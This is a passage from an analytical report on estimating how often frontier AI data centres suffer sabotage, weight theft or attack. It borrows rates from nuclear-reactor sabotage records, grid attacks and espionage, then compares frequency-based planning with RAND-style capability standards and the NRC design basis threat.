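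A nuclear plant often has more than one reactor, so a reactor-year is not the same as a site-year. If plants averaged two reactors each, the rate per site would be double the rate per reactor, and 100 sites would have a 63 percent chance of at least one act of sabotage in ten years. The reactor is a sensible unit if each extra one brings its own staff and equipment, and so more opportunity for sabotage, but counting sites is probably better if the same few hundred people can reach everything on the site.

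These figures all assume that the list is complete. NuFAD contains three of 11 suspected acts from the early 1980s. If it recorded the same share of acts in other years, the true rate would be 11/3 times as high, or 18 per 10,000 reactor-years, and the chance for 100 reactors over ten years would rise from 39 to 84 percent. If NuFAD contains 60 percent of such acts, a more generous estimate, the chance would be 56 percent.

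The correction is therefore at least as uncertain as the count. If the 11 cases are treated as a random sample, finding three of them recorded is compatible with a recording rate of 6 to 61 percent, so the multiplier could be from 1.6 to 17. The sample also comes from one country over about three years, and there is little reason to expect the same recording rate in Lithuania in 1992.

The rate calculated earlier from the NRC's 32 "possibly deliberate" acts is about 60 times the NuFAD rate, but those acts are a different and much milder kind of event. Multiplying the NuFAD rate by 60 would therefore give a rate for these milder events.

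### Rates that change

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but the eight events are bunched in time. The IAEA gives the number of reactors operating at the end of each year, so the exposure can be split by period.

| Period | Events | Reactor-years (approx.) | Rate per 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1979 | 0 | 1,700 | 0 | 0–22 |
| 1979–1985 | 5 | 1,950 | 26 | 8–60 |
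| 1986–2014 | 3 | 12,400 | 2.4 | 0.5–7.1 |

The rate in the middle period is more than ten times the rate in the later period. If the rate had been constant, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of five or more of the eight events falling in those seven years. This figure overstates the evidence against a constant rate, because the period was chosen after looking at the data, and any list of eight events will have a busiest stretch. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to explain by chance alone.

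All five events from the middle period were American. The United States had accumulated 4,012 reactor-years by the end of 2014, which gives it a rate of 12 events per 10,000 reactor-years, compared with 2.5 for the rest of the world. Perhaps American workers had more grievances, or the plants were easier to tamper with. But American regulators were also investigating suspected sabotage in those years, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had drawn press attention to nuclear plants. Tampering at a Soviet reactor in 1981 would probably never have reached a Western newspaper. We therefore can't tell from the list whether sabotage rose in this period or was only detected and reported more often.

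For a forecast, the recent rate of 2.4 is probably a better starting point than the overall rate of 5.0, though it is based on only three events and its interval includes 5.0. One compromise is to give the data from before 1986 half weight. This means using a gamma prior of 2.5 events in about 1,830 reactor-years, which gives an estimate of 3.9 per 10,000 reactor-years. The half weight is a judgement, so an analyst should also show the estimates that other weights produce.

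### Attacks that come in groups

The Poisson model also assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. Attacks often violate this assumption, because a group that succeeds may try again and others may copy it. A simple check is to compare the variance of the counts with their mean, which should be roughly equal under a Poisson process.

De Cauwer and colleagues give the number of attacks on the nuclear industry in each decade:

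| Decade | Attacks in the GTD |
|---|---|
| 1971–1980 | 29 |
| 1981–1990 | 19 |
| 1991–2000 | 18 |
| 2001–2010 | 7 |
| 2011–2020 | 18 |

The mean is 18.2 attacks per decade and the variance is 60.7, more than three times as large. Under a Poisson model with that mean, 95 percent of decades would have between 10 and 27 attacks. Two of the five decades fall outside that range.

De Cauwer and colleagues ran a chi-square test on the difference between decades. Such a test adds up the squared gaps between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. With 18.2 attacks expected in every decade, the sum is

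$$\frac{10.8^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 11.2^2 + 0.2^2}{18.2} \approx 13.3$$

The paper reports a value of 74.8, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 that chance alone would produce such a difference. The five counts instead give 13.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 100. The paper refers readers to an online appendix for the test, so 74.8 may come from a different comparison. The five counts still support the conclusion that the decades differ, but much less strongly.

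The counts may also contain an error. The paper's text describes a violent protest in Buan, South Korea, that injured 60 people in 2003, but its table shows 67 injuries for 1971–1980 and none for 2001–2010. If the table puts the protest in the wrong decade, the counts should be 28 for 1971–1980 and 8 for 2001–2010. The test statistic then falls to 11.0, and the probability rises to about 1 in 40.

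One man carried out seven of the 18 attacks in the last decade, all in 2015. De Cauwer and colleagues treated coordinated attacks as one incident but counted his separately. Merging his attacks into one campaign reduces the last decade's count to 12 and makes the decades differ more, because his attacks had raised the count in an otherwise quieter period. Something else must therefore explain the differences between decades, such as the decline of the separatist groups that carried out ten of the attacks in the 1970s.

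There are two common ways to deal with clustering. The first keeps the individual attacks but widens the interval by the square root of the ratio between variance and mean. For the GTD counts this is about 1.8, so an interval of 91 plus or minus 19 attacks becomes 91 plus or minus 34. Five decades are too few to measure that ratio well, but assuming that it equals one is clearly worse. (A related method lets the rate vary from decade to decade according to a gamma distribution, which produces what statisticians call a negative binomial model.)

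The second way is to count campaigns and then estimate the number of attacks in each. This suits the 2026 strikes on data centres, in which two wars damaged about 17 sites. If the sites are treated as 17 independent events, the 95 percent interval for the expected count is 9.9 to 27.2, and the upper limit is less than three times the lower one. If the two wars are counted instead, the interval is 0.24 to 7.2, and the upper limit is 30 times the lower one. The second interval reflects much better how little is known about how often such wars occur.

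Grouping also changes the forecast for any single year. Suppose a war of this kind begins once every five years and damages 8.5 data centres on average, all in its first year. The long-run average is 1.7 damaged sites a year. A Poisson model of individual strikes would give an 18 percent chance of a year with no damage, while a Poisson model of wars would give 82 percent. Most years would pass without damage, but a few would be far worse than the strike model predicts. This matters to an insurer or a cloud company with many sites in one region, because it could lose several together.

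### Rare, very large losses

A rate of incidents doesn't measure their size, and a few events often account for most of the harm. The protest in Buan caused 60 of the 117 injuries in the GTD's nuclear cases, more than the other 90 incidents combined. Property damage is similarly uneven. De Cauwer and colleagues found 21 incidents with losses below $1 million and three with losses of $1.2 million, $2.5 million and $5.6 million. More than half of the entries have no figure for losses.

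Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if very large events, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. If losses follow such a distribution, an average taken from a short record can be badly wrong. Suppose that out of every 100 incidents, 90 cost $1 million, nine cost $10 million and one costs $1 billion. The true average is $11.8 million. A record of 50 incidents has a 61 percent chance of containing no billion-dollar incident, and its average will then be about $1.8 million. If it contains exactly one, the average will be about $22 million. An average taken from 50 incidents will therefore almost certainly be wrong, and will usually be too low.

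Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, estimated the chance of an attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next-deadliest attack in their data. They fitted several heavy-tailed curves to the deadliest attacks, then repeated the fitting on many random resamples of the data to see how much the estimate varied. They put the chance of at least one attack that large since 1968 at between 11 and 35 percent. An attack of that size was therefore unlikely in any given year but not especially surprising over four decades.

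Their range is wide even though they had thousands of deadly attacks to work with. Eight acts of sabotage are too few to support a curve of this kind. Halverson and colleagues give a cost only for Surry, about $810,000, and none of the eight is known to have released radiation. With zero releases in eight acts, the upper bound on the share that would cause one is 31 percent, which is too high to be useful. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst has to add information from outside the record, such as an engineering study of what a saboteur could achieve.

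An incident list can be used to estimate, at most, the rate of ordinary events. Multiplying that rate by the loss from the worst event would exaggerate the risk, while using the average recorded loss would probably understate it. It is safer to estimate separate rates for small and large losses, and to acknowledge that the rate for large losses is mostly judgement.

### What to report with a rate

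"One act of sabotage per 2,000 reactor-years" is easy to quote and nearly impossible to check. A reader needs four more things:

- *The count*, with the definition behind it, the list it came from, and the number of separate people or campaigns responsible.
- *The exposure*, with its unit and dates.
- *The interval*, with the method used and, for a Bayesian estimate, the prior.
- *The correction* for missing cases, with the evidence for it and the uncorrected rate beside it.

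The full estimate for reactors is based on eight apparent acts of insider sabotage in NuFAD between 1961 and 2014, two with a named culprit, over 16,097 reactor-years. The uncorrected rate is 5.0 per 10,000 reactor-years, with an exact 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 9.8, assuming independent events and a constant rate. If NuFAD contains between 27 and 60 percent of such acts, the corrected rate is between 8 and 18 per 10,000, not including the statistical uncertainty from having so few events. The rate since 1986 is about half the rate for the whole period.

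## Carrying a rate over to an AI site

The reactor estimate describes reactors, so before applying it to an AI data centre, an analyst has to argue that the two are alike in the ways that matter, then decide how much weight to give the similarity.

### One site, many classes

A frontier AI campus is a data centre, a heavy user of electricity, a guarded industrial site, a store of secrets and, in some towns, an unpopular development. Each description puts it in a different reference class, with a different rate of attack. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

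The logician John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but together they don't determine how likely the move is to help an Englishman with tuberculosis. His doctor needs figures for English people with tuberculosis, and there may be hardly any.

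The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class sits inside another. For example, an analyst can use reactors since 1986 rather than reactors of all periods if there are enough events. The rule doesn't help when two classes only overlap, as in Venn's example. It also doesn't specify how many events make a statistic reliable, so it's unclear whether three would be enough.

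Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem, often treated as a flaw in the view that probabilities are frequencies, also arises in other interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A Bayesian analyst therefore can't avoid it by calling the borrowed rate a prior, because somebody still has to choose the record the prior is based on.

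Statistics can help a little with choosing a reference class. A blog post from the University of Kent describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to use Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. This makes the choice consistent, but it requires data on past outcomes, and frontier AI sites have hardly any. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem becomes milder for someone making many predictions at once, though statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. For example, an insurer with 10,000 warehouses can check its classes against the claims that come in, which the owner of one AI campus can't do.

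Venn's patient was English and had tuberculosis, so he belonged to both classes, but an AI campus is neither a reactor nor a substation. It shares only a wider class with reactors, such as well-guarded industrial sites, and reactors are the part of that class with good records. Applying the reactor rate to an AI campus assumes either that reactors are typical of the wider class or that the analyst can adjust for the differences.

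### How RAND chose its analogues

Planners in the American nuclear programme faced the same shortage of cases in the late 1970s. The RAND study *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs* (DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues, 1978) examined five kinds of action that might resemble a future attack on a nuclear site: major armed robberies and burglaries, terrorist assaults, commando raids, industrial sabotage, and symbolic bombings. To help designers of security systems, it compared the attackers' aims, planning skills, equipment and transport, and how long each action took.

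In *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs*, Reinstedt and Westbury (1980) compiled the database of 121 sophisticated or high-value crimes that Hoffman and colleagues later reused. They recorded the number of culprits, the value of the loot, and any violence, deception or coercion, and discussed in detail seven crimes that they thought especially similar to a nuclear one. Insiders took part in 36 of the 121 crimes, and were more likely to be involved when the loot was worth more.

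They also found that crimes involving insiders had an unusually high arrest rate. This may be partly an illusion, because investigators often learn that a crime had inside help only after they catch somebody. An unsolved robbery with inside help would look like the work of outsiders.

The RAND researchers did not turn these collections into a rate. In *Motivations and Possible Actions of Potential Criminal Adversaries of US Nuclear Programs*, Bass, Jenkins and colleagues (1980) concluded that defenders should expect a "surprisingly wide range of threats", which describes the variety of threats, not their frequency. A decade later, Hoffman and colleagues said that relying on analogues could lead only to "hypothetical extrapolation". They had included any insider crime that shared even one attribute with a possible nuclear crime. That rule is sensible for collecting ideas about what an attacker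 might do but unsuitable for estimating a rate, since almost any crime shares one attribute with almost any other.

Researchers working for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory went further with the statistics. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversary modeling* used bank fraud as the analogue for insiders, and aircraft hijackings and hostage-taking for outsiders. Heineke (1980), in *The Insider Threat to Secure Facilities*, then analysed 313 bank frauds, 461 computer crimes, and thefts of drugs from manufacturers and distributors. For the bank frauds, he fitted an equation for the potential loss in thousands of dollars:

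$$\text{loss} = -102 + 35P + 142E + 87T + 99M + 9.6S - 0.016B$$

$P$ is the number of culprits, and $E$, $T$ or $M$ equals one if the most senior culprit was an executive, a top manager or a lower manager, respectively. $S$ grades the bank's size from 1 to 20, and $B$ is its insurance against dishonest staff, in thousands of dollars. So an executive takes about $142,000 more than a clerk at the same bank, and each extra conspirator adds about $35,000.

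An analyst would borrow a relationship from this work, such as larger targets losing more, and not a rate. A relationship seems safer to borrow because it might hold in two industries with very different amounts of crime. But this equation barely works even for banks, so it is unlikely to work for an AI company. Its test statistics imply that it explains only about 8 percent of the variation in losses. For a lone clerk at a small bank with average insurance, it predicts a loss of minus $41,300, which is impossible. The report's own table gives $3,500 for this case, apparently because Heineke added the insurance term instead of subtracting it.

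### Tests of likeness

The RAND studies assessed whether a crime resembled a nuclear crime in general. It is better to assess the resemblance separately for each type of loss, because a class of crimes can be a good match for damage but a bad one for theft. Five features seem to matter most.

| Test | Damage or shutdown | Covert tampering | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's motive | Protest, local anger, war | Grievance, rivalry | Money, advantage for a state or rival firm |
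| Value of the target | Lost computing, publicity | A spoiled model or lost research time | Training costs and a technical lead |
| Guarding that matters | Perimeter and response force | Supervision of staff, checks on their work | Control over who can reach and move the files |
| People with access | Matters little, since outsiders can do it | Staff who can alter the work or equipment | Anyone who can copy the weights, including partners |
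| Would the owner notice? | Almost certainly | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Closest class | Attacks on power grids | Insider sabotage at reactors | Espionage |

Hoffman and colleagues saw one main weakness in their analogues' motives. Nearly all the criminals wanted money and secrecy, whereas someone attacking a nuclear site for a cause would want publicity. This difference is a serious objection to using the cases to predict nuclear terrorism, but it matters much less for stolen weights, because a spy or a corrupt employee wants secrecy as much as an embezzler does. Cases that RAND considered doubtful analogues for nuclear terrorism may therefore be better analogues for weight theft.

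The value test is harder to apply because the value of AI sites keeps changing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* includes capable states and sophisticated insiders in its threat model, and assumes that the threat grows as models improve. Reinstedt and Westbury's finding about loot is consistent with that assumption, but it concerns who takes part in a crime once somebody commits it, so it doesn't show how much more often people attack a target worth twice as much.

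The calculation can account for the number of people with access. Suppose a reactor has 800 staff who could sabotage it. Five acts per 10,000 reactor-years is then about 0.6 per million worker-years. At an AI site where only 100 people can interfere with a training run, the same rate per person gives 0.6 acts per 10,000 site-years, an eighth of the reactor figure. Both staff numbers are invented, but the example shows that applying a reactor's per-site rate to an AI site assumes that a similar number of people have access at both.

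Whether anyone would notice tampering depends partly on how often hardware fails in a similar way. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley of draft American government guidance, lists "silent data corruption" among the threats to AI computing. The term usually means hardware faults that change results without an error message.

### When nothing is missing

The comparison with nuclear theft is flawed because copying model weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves the originals intact.

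A gap in the stock gives the owner repeated chances to discover a theft. Suppose each annual stock check has a 20 percent chance of finding a given shortage. After ten independent checks, the chance that at least one has found it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. A company has its best chance of catching someone copying weights during the copying. If that chance is also 20 percent, the chance that the company has discovered the theft ten years later may still be about 20 percent, unless the copy turns up somewhere.

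Uranium thefts can also go unnoticed. According to Camp and Williams, the Podolsk institute did not know that any material was missing, and police caught Leonid Smirnov through a chance encounter. Repeated checks are also not fully independent. If a thief takes less than the measurement error, the tenth check is as likely to miss the loss as the first. The contrast with weights is therefore strongest for items that staff can count, such as fuel assemblies, and much weaker for the powders and liquids that thieves have mostly taken.

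Stealing weights can also leave a different kind of trace, in network records. IAPS points out that the files are so large, on the scale of terabytes, that nobody can memorise them and moving them in secret is difficult. A company that records what leaves its network can search those records later, which gives it some of the repeated chances to detect a theft that uranium offers. But this only works if the records exist and somebody has a reason to look.

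Even a theft that the owner notices may not become public. IAPS reports that OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Nothing in that account suggests that weights were taken, but it does show that the chance of the owner noticing a theft and the chance of the public hearing about it need separate estimates.

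On balance, espionage is preferable to nuclear theft as the class for stolen weights, because photographing a document leaves the original in place, as copying weights does, while stealing uranium removes it. Spy cases also show how long theft by copying can last. The American naval specialist John Walker helped the Soviet Union decrypt more than a million messages over nearly twenty years, according to Camp and Williams. The AI industry is so young that a theft hidden for even half that time would still be missing from its record.

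### A rate given the guards

Reactors have fences, armed guards and screened staff, and their low rate of sabotage was observed with those protections in place. Anyone who applies that rate to a less protected site assumes the protections made no difference.

Guards reduce losses in two ways. They stop some attempts, and they put some people off trying. If $g$ stands for the level of guarding,

$$\text{loss rate}(g) = \text{attempts}(g) \times \text{chance of success}(g)$$

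Suppose that eight people per 1,000 site-years would attack a certain kind of site if it were easy. Strong security deters six of them and defeats 95 percent of the attempts by the other two, so the loss rate is 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 per 10,000 site-years. At a weakly guarded site of the same kind, all eight try and half succeed, so the loss rate is 40 per 10,000. The rate from the well-guarded sites would therefore underestimate the rate at weakly guarded ones by a factor of 40. Nobody could tell this from the record alone, because it would include the two attempts but not the six people who were deterred. Deterred attackers rarely become known, though one man said in 1978 that security had deterred him from bombing the Trojan plant.

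RAND's researchers had this problem in reverse. Hoffman and colleagues stressed that none of the organisations in their database had security equivalent to a nuclear facility's, so a rate taken from those banks and warehouses would have been too high for a weapons plant. They describe a partial remedy from a 1980 study for the NRC by Mullen and colleagues. Of its 115 insider crimes, that study treated the 45 that happened under strong safeguards as highly analogous to nuclear ones. Sorting cases by level of protection is probably the most useful method an analyst can copy from that period, though it cut this sample by more than half.

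The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier AI companies were finishing the second of RAND's five security levels and moving towards the third, which is meant to cope with advanced criminal groups or insiders. The speaker stressed that the companies don't publish this. If the guess is roughly right, a rate from reactors is more likely to be too low for an AI site than too high. This applies more to theft and tampering than to physical damage, because RAND's levels mostly concern protecting weights.

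Physical security also changes over time. In AFCOM's 2026 survey, 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months. Even a rate calculated from data centres would therefore describe sites whose security has since changed.

### Borrowing a tenth of the reactor record

An analyst can still use the reactor record as a weak prior for AI sites and let the sites' own experience gradually replace it. As with the half weight for the older reactor data, the analyst multiplies both the events and the exposure by the chosen weight, which keeps the same average rate but makes it much less certain. Statisticians call the result a *power prior*.

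Without the doubtful Palo Verde case, the reactor record has seven acts of apparent insider sabotage in about 16,000 reactor-years. Weighting this record by one-tenth and rounding the exposure down gives a gamma prior with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1{,}500$. The rounding raises the prior rate from 4.3 to 4.7 per 10,000 reactor-years, a negligible change compared with the other uncertainties.

Now suppose that AI sites have built up 500 site-years. The figure is illustrative, and frontier sites alone have far fewer. If nobody has sabotaged any of them, the estimate is

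$$\frac{0.7 + 0}{1{,}500 + 500} = 0.00035$$

or 3.5 per 10,000 site-years. With one act of sabotage it is 1.7 / 2,000, or 8.5 per 10,000. A single event more than doubles the estimate. The 95 percent intervals run from 0.02 to 15 in the first case and from 0.8 to 25 in the second, so the two estimates are less different than they look.

The weight is again a judgement. Other weights give these rates per 10,000 site-years:

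| Weight on the reactor record | Prior | No event | One event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 events in 15,000 years | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| One-tenth | 0.7 in 1,500 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| One-hundredth | 0.07 in 150 | 1.1 | 16.5 |

In the column for no event, giving the reactors less weight makes the AI sites look safer. That makes no sense, because doubting a comparison is not evidence of safety. It happens because a gamma prior with a very small $a$ puts most of its probability on rates close to zero. An analyst who uses a small weight to express ignorance should keep $a$ from falling much below 0.5. For example, adding 0.5 to the count in the last row raises its estimate with no events from 1.1 to 8.8.

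These figures also treat the records as complete. If the reactor list contains 40 percent of the sabotage that happened, and AI companies notice and disclose only 10 percent of theirs, then the 1,500 years of prior exposure count as 600, and the 500 AI site-years without reported sabotage count as 50. The estimate becomes 0.7 / 650, or 10.8 per 10,000, about three times the original. The AI sites' record now has almost no influence on the estimate, which is appropriate if nine in ten acts would stay hidden.

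### Trying a different class

The American power grid offers a second starting point. It had 26 physical attacks or acts of sabotage in 2022, and the earlier assumption of 50,000 substations gives 50,000 site-years. At one-tenth weight, this record counts as 2.6 events in 5,000 site-years. If the attackers had chosen only from the 500 most prominent substations, it would count as 2.6 events in 50 site-years.

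The grid class consists mostly of attacks by outsiders and the reactor class of sabotage by insiders, so a careful analyst would estimate the two rates separately and add them. But someone asked for "the rate of deliberate damage at an AI site" could easily start from either class. The table shows the estimate each would give, in events per 10,000 site-years.

| Class, at one-tenth weight | 40 quiet site-years | 500 quiet site-years | 500 site-years, one event |
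|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| All substations | 5.2 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 500 prominent substations | 289 | 47 | 65 |

After 500 site-years without an attack, the highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest. After 40 site-years, which is closer to the record available for frontier sites, it is 64 times the lowest. Most of the spread comes from choosing which substations to count within a single class.

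The AI sites' own record can help an analyst choose among the three classes. The chance of 500 quiet site-years would be about 0.2 percent if the prior from prominent substations were right, compared with 82 percent under the reactor prior. After that many quiet site-years, an analyst who began by trusting all three classes equally would give almost no weight to prominent substations. After only 40, that class would still have about 10 percent of the weight. The average rate across the three classes would then be 33 per 10,000, and nearly nine-tenths of it would come from prominent substations, even though the analyst considered them the least likely class.

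So the estimate for a new kind of site can depend mainly on a possibility the analyst thinks is unlikely. Reporting only the average would hide this. It is better to show the estimate for each class with its weight.

The rates for reactors and ordinary substations are both about 5 per 10,000, but this is probably a coincidence, because the rates are low for different reasons. Reactors attract attention but are hard to attack, while most substations are easy to attack but interest almost nobody. Suppose that a reactor attracts ten times as many would-be attackers as a substation, and that its guards stop or deter nine in ten of them. The two rates would then be equal, but a site as famous as the reactor and as easy to attack as the substation would have ten times that rate.

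### War, hostility, growth and adaptation

An analyst who has settled on a peacetime rate still has to allow for conditions that the older records don't share.

War is best added as a separate term, because multiplying a rate of employee sabotage by some factor for war makes little sense:

$$\text{total rate} = \text{peacetime rate} + \text{yearly chance of war} \times \text{chance of a hit, given war}$$

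With a 1 percent yearly chance of war and a 10 percent chance that a given site is hit, the second part is 10 per 10,000, almost three times the peacetime estimate of 3.5. The strikes of 2026 give some data on the chance of a hit. Ukraine struck three of Yandex's five large data centres within four days, but that rate is too high for data centres in general, because Yandex was chosen as an example for having been attacked. The chance of war is a political judgement that depends on the country. According to Bloomberg Government, some companies have started to consider location when they review a site's exposure.

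Public hostility mainly affects attempts by outsiders, and the attacks it provokes tend to come in campaigns. The mast fires in Britain and the bombings of Pacific Gas and Electric are good evidence that campaigns happen. They don't show how often campaigns start, because nobody has counted the industries that people resented without attacking. If a campaign comes in one year out of ten and multiplies the quiet-year rate by 20, the long-run average is 0.9 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 times the quiet-year rate. The one-in-ten frequency and the multiplier of 20 are both judgements, and an owner who sees threats increasing should use the higher campaign rate for now.

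If the rate per site stays the same, the expected number of events grows in proportion to the number of sites, which can be counted from construction records. How growth affects the rate itself is much less certain. If the number of people willing to burn a data centre is fixed, the rate falls as sites are added, because the same ten attacks a year are spread over 1,000 sites instead of 100. But new sites also bring more neighbours and staff, so the number of attackers could grow as fast as the number of sites. No record of attacks on AI sites is long enough to separate these effects, so it seems reasonable to leave the rate per site unchanged and widen its uncertainty range.

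The hardest thing to allow for is that attackers adapt. Unlike a storm, an arsonist might hit a substation because the one next to it has put up a wall. Hoffman and colleagues found that three-quarters of the violent crimes in their sample happened at guarded targets. They suggest that good security makes force necessary and that guarded targets hold more valuable things. If the first explanation is right, better guarding partly changes the kind of attack instead of preventing it, and a rate for one method will be wrong as soon as attackers switch to another. Counting all methods together avoids some of this problem, because a switch in methods changes the total less than it changes the rate for each method.

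A count of past cases can't include a method that nobody has used yet. An analyst can lower the weight on old cases or raise the upper end of the range, but has no data on how much to adjust either one.

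## Planning by past frequency or by attacker capability

People who write security standards for AI companies usually choose an attacker, describe what that attacker could do, and work out what protection would be enough, without using a rate of attack. They use past incidents mainly as proof that a kind of attack is possible.

### What RAND did with past cases

RAND's 2024 study of model weights lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, from bribing an employee to seizing a building with soldiers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity. A vector went on the list if RAND found at least one real case in which it had worked, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. Further documented successes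 made no difference to whether a vector was listed.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. A score is a rough likelihood that one operation by an attacker who wants the weights succeeds against an ordinary technology company with basic security. It does not account for how many such attackers there are. RAND notes that repeated attempts make at least one success more likely. If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10 percent with two attempts and 92 percent with 50.

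These scores help set the requirements. A protective measure belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it guards against. Eight vectors are probably infeasible for everyone except states, so a company worried only about criminals and its own staff can skip the measures against them.

RAND cites few physical cases. For armed break-ins, it cites a burglary at a Chicago data centre, almost certainly the CI Host case on HostDime's list. For military takeovers, it cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country, and the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. None of these attackers is known to have wanted model weights.

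RAND also quotes two figures that look like frequencies but cannbe turned into a rate per company. Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 reported American data breaches had a physical element, but this is a share of known breaches. The other figure, 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, counts one country's operations against all its targets.

RAND warns against relying on detected operations, because doing so would underestimate both the feasibility and the frequency of advanced attacks. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. However, the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about weaker attackers' abilities. Their scores are therefore least reliable for the same attackers who are most often missing from incident records.

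### Three standards from 2026

RAND extended the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 attack vectors and describe five security levels matched to the same five levels of attacker. Their framework, which they call conditional, describes what it would probably take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and the company decides whether that protection is worth the cost.

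That decision requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at only level 2 because it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. The method therefore leaves the company to estimate the likelihood itself, possibly with no better evidence than RAND had.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single attacker at the top of RAND's scale. The attacker's operation is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft adds requirements to an existing catalogue of American government security controls. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, so that AI companies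 could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

The design also depends on which losses a company wants to prevent. Thiergart and colleagues apply different physical requirements depending on whether a company is mainly worried about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for comment until 25 September 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to find threats that the differences create. This approach also borrows from an older class, but it borrows a set of protections, so it doesn't depend on how often anyone has attacked a supercomputer. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to other work, so it offers little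 help with most of the physical attacks in the incident record.

### The design basis threat in practice

American nuclear plants have planned by attacker capability for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets their *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers a plant must be prepared to defend against.

Incidents have abruptly changed the NRC's design basis threat. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs, after the car intrusion at Three Mile Island and the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, both in February 1993. It revised the threat again in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. No nuclear plant was attacked that day, but the attacks changed what the NRC believed a terrorist group could organise.

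Between such shocks, NRC staff read intelligence reports and judge which apply to nuclear plants. GAO found this process generally logical, but could not clearly link some of the resulting changes to an analysis of the terrorist threat. Congress had also told the NRC to consider 12 factors. The factors that the Congressional Research Service (2008) mentions, such as large explosive devices and attackers who know how a plant operates, concern what attackers could do rather than how often they have done it.

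When there is no attack rate to check against, the cost of defence can influence how planners describe the attacker. *GAO Report*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes GAO as finding that the NRC seemed to base the threat for two especially sensitive sites on what the industry "considered feasible to defend against". According to POGO, the sites held the same material as government weapons sites but prepared for about half as many attackers. GAO recommended separating the analysts who assess the threat from the staff who collect industry feedback. NRC (2006) supported the idea, and GAO later recorded it as implemented. Organisations that write AI security standards could use the same separation, since they too consult the companies that would have to pay for the defences.

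The design basis threat also has an upper limit. A separate rule excuses American reactor owners from protecting against attacks by an enemy of the United States. It dates from a time when, according to the Congressional Research Service, people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The rule leaves defence against a foreign military to the government, which seems reasonable for a power company, but the risk of such an attack remains.

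Where to draw such lines is again in dispute. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a broad revision of the agency's security rules. The NRC says the new framework would address "credible risks", and its chairman said the old rules reflected the threats of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the aim is to save reactor owners money and that the plan would leave plants more vulnerable. Deciding which risks are credible requires judging how likely they are, so even a standard based on attacker capability depends partly on estimates of likelihood.

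### How frequencies mislead

Brown and Cox (2011) make the best-known case against relying on frequencies in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They criticise a US Department of Homeland Security formula that calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage. Because attackers adapt, these probabilities depend on what attackers learn and how the defender has prepared. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, publishing the ranking makes it inaccurate.

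Past success rates can point the wrong way even when every count is accurate. Brown and Cox invent a record of two types of attack by two kinds of attacker:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B succeeds about twice as often as type A for each kind of attacker. In the bottom row, type A seems to succeed four times as often as type B, but only because elite attackers have mostly chosen type A. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If better defences push elite attackers towards type B, their success rate will rise.

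An incident database can reduce this problem by recording how skilled the attackers were, where known. NuFAD's published fields don't include skill, so an overall success rate from NuFAD could mislead in this way.

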